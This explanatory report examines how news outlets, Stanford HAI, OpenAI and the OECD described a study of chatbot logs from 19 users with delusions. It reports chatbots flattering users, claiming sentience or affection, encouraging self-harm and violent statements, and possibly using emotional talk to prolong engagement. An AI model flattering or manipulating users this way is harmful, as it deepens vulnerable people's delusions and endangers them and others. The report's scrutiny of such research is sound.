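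| Small in Entrepreneur | More than 70% | Yes | No |
| Dupré in Futurism | More than 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Stanford HAI | None given | No | No |

Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* gave the fullest account of the study's limits. She explained that the vast majority of the logs came from GPT-4o users and that the team had too little data to compare models. She also quoted Moore describing the suicidal and violent conversations as "edge cases" within the group. Small wrote that the study "did not specify which chatbot platforms were involved", but the paper names both GPT-4o and GPT-5 and gives their shares.

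### Two-thirds, 70% or 80%?

The "nearly two-thirds" in Singh's article matches the 65.0% of chatbot messages coded as praise, encouragement or reassurance. That is only one of the sycophancy codes, and the "more than 70%" figure covers all of them.

Awesome Capital's *Chatbots fueling delusions, self-harm and unhealthy emotional attachments in users* (2026), a blog post from 19 March, gives the figure as "more than 80%". That number comes from the paper's introduction, which conflicts with a caption later in the paper. All three figures can be traced to the paper, so the differences between them need not mean that journalists were careless or that the estimate was rising.

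### Errors in the retelling

Some coverage misreported other figures. Singh reported that chatbots supported harmful actions in about 10% of replies to violent statements. The paper's figure is 33.3%, more than three times as high. Someone probably confused it with the paper's 9.9% figure for encouraging self-harm.

Singh also wrote that the chatbot suggested it had become conscious in about 20% of romantic exchanges, but the matching figure in the study, 21.2%, is a share of all chatbot messages. The article said romantic discussions often contained delusional messages from users, whereas Moore and colleagues found that users expressed fewer delusions just after a romantic message.

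The *Financial Times* also claimed that chatbots agreed with delusional messages in over half of their responses. This claim does not appear in the paper's results section or its table of frequencies. It may come from an earlier draft or from the newspaper's own reading of a chart.

Patriquin wrote at the start of his article that nearly half of the chatbots' conversations showed signs of delusion, but he confused conversations with messages. The paper's figure of more than 45% is a share of messages, including those written by users. A few very long conversations could contain most of the delusional messages, and most conversations could contain none.

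He also wrote that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts "in a third of the messages". The reported rate applies only to the 82 times a user made a violent statement. A third of all the messages in the study would be about 130,000.

According to Dupré, claims of sentience appeared in "all 19 conversations". The study covered 19 logs containing 4,761 conversations, and Moore and colleagues report such claims in all but one log. The mistake is understandable, since they write elsewhere that every participant saw the chatbot misrepresent "its sentience or ability", which combines two codes.

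Small's article reports most of the numbers accurately, but its introduction presents the study as revealing that "many people fell into 'delusional spirals'". The study could not show this because it covered 19 people, all selected for signs of delusion.

### How correlation became cause

Dupré wrote that claims of sentience and intimacy "were found to double user engagement". The study found only that such messages were more common in long conversations. The difference was also smaller for sentience than for romance, although a loosely worded caption in the paper suggests that both doubled the length of conversations.

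Moore's own comments may have encouraged this reading. He told Patriquin it was as if chatbots had "sort of discovered the strategy" of talking about feelings to make people stay. This is a reasonable hypothesis, because training that rewards replies people like could produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. But the team had no data on how companies trained the models. Moore was more careful with Dupré, saying that chatbots seemed to "encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

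Journalists who wrote that chatbots had caused the delusions went beyond the evidence, but not always beyond the paper's language. Moore and colleagues state near the end of the paper that their work shows correlations and that other research must establish causes. But in the introduction they refer to "the power of generative AI-enabled tools to induce states of delusion", and in the abstract they call the cases "veridically harmful", meaning that the harm really happened.

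### Stanford's announcement

Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) omitted more of the caveats than most of the news reports, even though it covered the university's own research. It described the data as "verbatim transcripts of 19 real conversations", which understates the number of conversations by a factor of 250. It also did not mention that the participants had volunteered because they had been harmed, that many came from a support group, or that most of the messages involved a model that ChatGPT no longer offered.

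According to the article, a spiral starts when a person presents a strange idea and the chatbot affirms it. That fits some of the logs, but not the physics case, where the chatbot made the original error. The announcement includes a useful qualification from Moore, who said that constant enthusiasm can be destabilising for someone "primed for delusion". This leaves open the possibility that the same behaviour does little harm to most people.

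Stanford HAI's announcement also differs from the paper in its policy advice. It says the researchers want lawmakers to treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, as a public health issue. The measures it lists are standards for flagging sensitive conversations, more openness about safety training and clear rules for crises. The paper does ask companies to share data with public health authorities, but its most specific policy proposal is that general-purpose chatbots should not claim to be sentient or express affection. The announcement omits this proposal, although it would change how chatbots talk more than the others would.

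HAI disclosed that it had partly funded the paper but did not mention OpenAI's gift or the API credits from OpenAI and Google. The paper's acknowledgements list the companies' support but do not name HAI.

Stanford's main news site then republished the article as *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026). The new headline presented an association as a cause, and a new summary repeated the error about 19 conversations. The summary also said the research revealed how bonds with chatbots create "dangerous feedback loops", but the chat log study did not test for these. Mehta and colleagues examined them only in their follow-up.

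### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the *Financial Times*, and Singh's article paraphrases the response. The company objected that the participants were unrepresentative and the models out of date. It also said it had supported the research by providing access to its tools but did not necessarily agree with the conclusions. OpenAI did not reply to The Logic before the outlet published its article.

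"Access to its tools" presumably refers to the API credits. The article's paraphrase leaves out OpenAI's gift of money or other support to the team, so the company looks less involved than it was. But the gift also makes it harder to dismiss the study as the work of people hostile to OpenAI.

The objection about newer models has become stronger since March, because GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o on *DelusionEval*. But OpenAI could not have cited that test, which came out in August. The Stanford paper reported that GPT-5 continued to show sycophancy and delusions, and GPT-5 was in ChatGPT until a month before the coverage began.

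In its reply, as Singh reports it, OpenAI did not mention the unreliable labels or how few people the violence figures describe, although Moore and colleagues disclose much of this in their appendix. A critic who had read the appendix could have made a stronger case against the 33.3% figure than the general point that 19 people are not typical.

### The support group's reply

Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, told Dupré that the findings were "consistent with what we have seen in the 350 cases" submitted to the group. He also said the study gave policymakers, clinicians and the public a documented basis for understanding the problem. He told Patriquin that the group was not at all surprised.

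This agreement is limited evidence because the group referred most of the participants, so the study and the group's experience are partly based on the same cases. Brisson's experience suggests that the themes in the logs were familiar to other members, but a clinic or company with no connection to the group would provide a more independent check.

### The OECD entry

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the study in its database of AI incidents as *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions*. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and its explanation of why the case counts as an incident. The page carries a notice that its contents do not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

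The entry claims more than the paper does. It states that chatbots "often encouraged or facilitated self-harm", but Moore and colleagues say this happened in a small number of cases. It also states that the chatbots' behaviour "directly led to psychological harm", which the study could not show.

The explanation refers to an "article" and mentions violence and the dissolution of families. Dupré's article ends with similar examples from other reporting, so the AI system may have mixed a journalist's background material with the study's results. **Anyone who quotes the entry as an OECD finding would be giving official authority to a machine's summary of news coverage.**

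The database entry could also mislead people who count incidents. It treats the study as one incident, although the study covers 19 people whose experiences took place at different times. Some of them had already told their stories to the press, so the same events might also appear in other entries.

### The same subject in court and among psychologists

A 2026 lawsuit over similar harm did not depend on the study. The mother of a victim of the February shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in the province's supreme court. According to Patriquin, she alleged that ChatGPT had given the attacker "information, guidance and assistance" in planning the attack. She had already sued by the day after the first reports on the study appeared, and her claim concerns what ChatGPT wrote to one person.

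The study could help only a little in such a case. It shows that a chatbot can encourage a user who talks about violence, which might matter if a company argued that nobody could have foreseen this. But a rate calculated from other people's conversations is weak evidence of what happened in the attacker's, and the attacker's own log would be much better.

In September, the American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) described psychologists as responding to "AI-induced psychological harm" and pressing for safeguards for vulnerable users. The term "AI-induced" implies that the chatbot caused the harm, but researchers have not settled whether it did. The association is separate from the American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the DSM.

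A survey of psychologists by APA gives some idea of professional opinion:

- 36% said their patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot to some degree.
- 15% said their patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions.
- 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, but 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so.
- 97% said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs.

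The 15% is a share of psychologists, not patients, so it could include a psychologist with one affected patient among a hundred. It is unrelated to the 15.5% of user messages that the chat log study coded as delusional. The 97% is the share of psychologists who think such harm is possible, which they could believe without having seen a case.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California already had laws on companion chatbots when Moore and colleagues published the study. Both laws address some of the same dangers.

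| | New York's AI companion law | California's Senate Bill 243 |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Operators must try to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to crisis services | Operators must have a published protocol to prevent suicidal content and refer users to crisis services |
| Telling users it is an AI | At the start of an interaction and at least every three hours | If a reasonable person might be misled; for known minors, always, with reminders every three hours |
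| Romantic or sexual behaviour | No specific rule | Limits on sexually explicit content for known minors |
| Enforcement | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

The disclosure rules would probably have done little for the 19 participants. They are meant to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but most of the delusions about chatbots in the logs did not involve that mistake. A participant who thought that a corporation was keeping the chatbot "enslaved" knew that it was an AI. A notice that "this is an AI, not a human" does not contradict the belief that the AI is conscious. It might even fit the delusion, if the user thinks the company is forcing the chatbot to deny what it is.

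The suicide rules address a more obvious danger, but a company can meet much of what they require by showing a crisis line number. Nearly all the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested already did something similar at first, but many stopped when the user refused. Neither law requires a similar protocol for threats against other people, where the chat log study reported its worst results.

It is also unclear how far the laws apply to a general assistant such as ChatGPT. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to do that, even if some people use it that way. California's definition is broader because it depends partly on whether a chatbot is capable of meeting a user's social needs. Nearly all the identifiable messages in the logs came from ChatGPT's models, so the laws would protect people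 like the participants only if they cover ChatGPT.

From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This is a small step towards the data sharing that Moore and colleagues want. But a count of referrals would not include the borderline conversations they consider most informative, and it could rise either because more users were in crisis or because a company got better at detecting them.

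Moore and colleagues cite an Illinois law from August 2025 that bans companies from offering therapy by AI. It would not cover most of the conversations in the logs, in which people used a general chatbot for physics, fiction or companionship. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty applies from August 2026 under the Act's timetable and has the same weakness as the American disclosure rules.

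Neither New York nor California prohibits a chatbot from telling an adult that it loves them or has become conscious. California's limits on sexual content protect only users the operator knows are minors, and every participant whose age the researchers recorded was at least 30.
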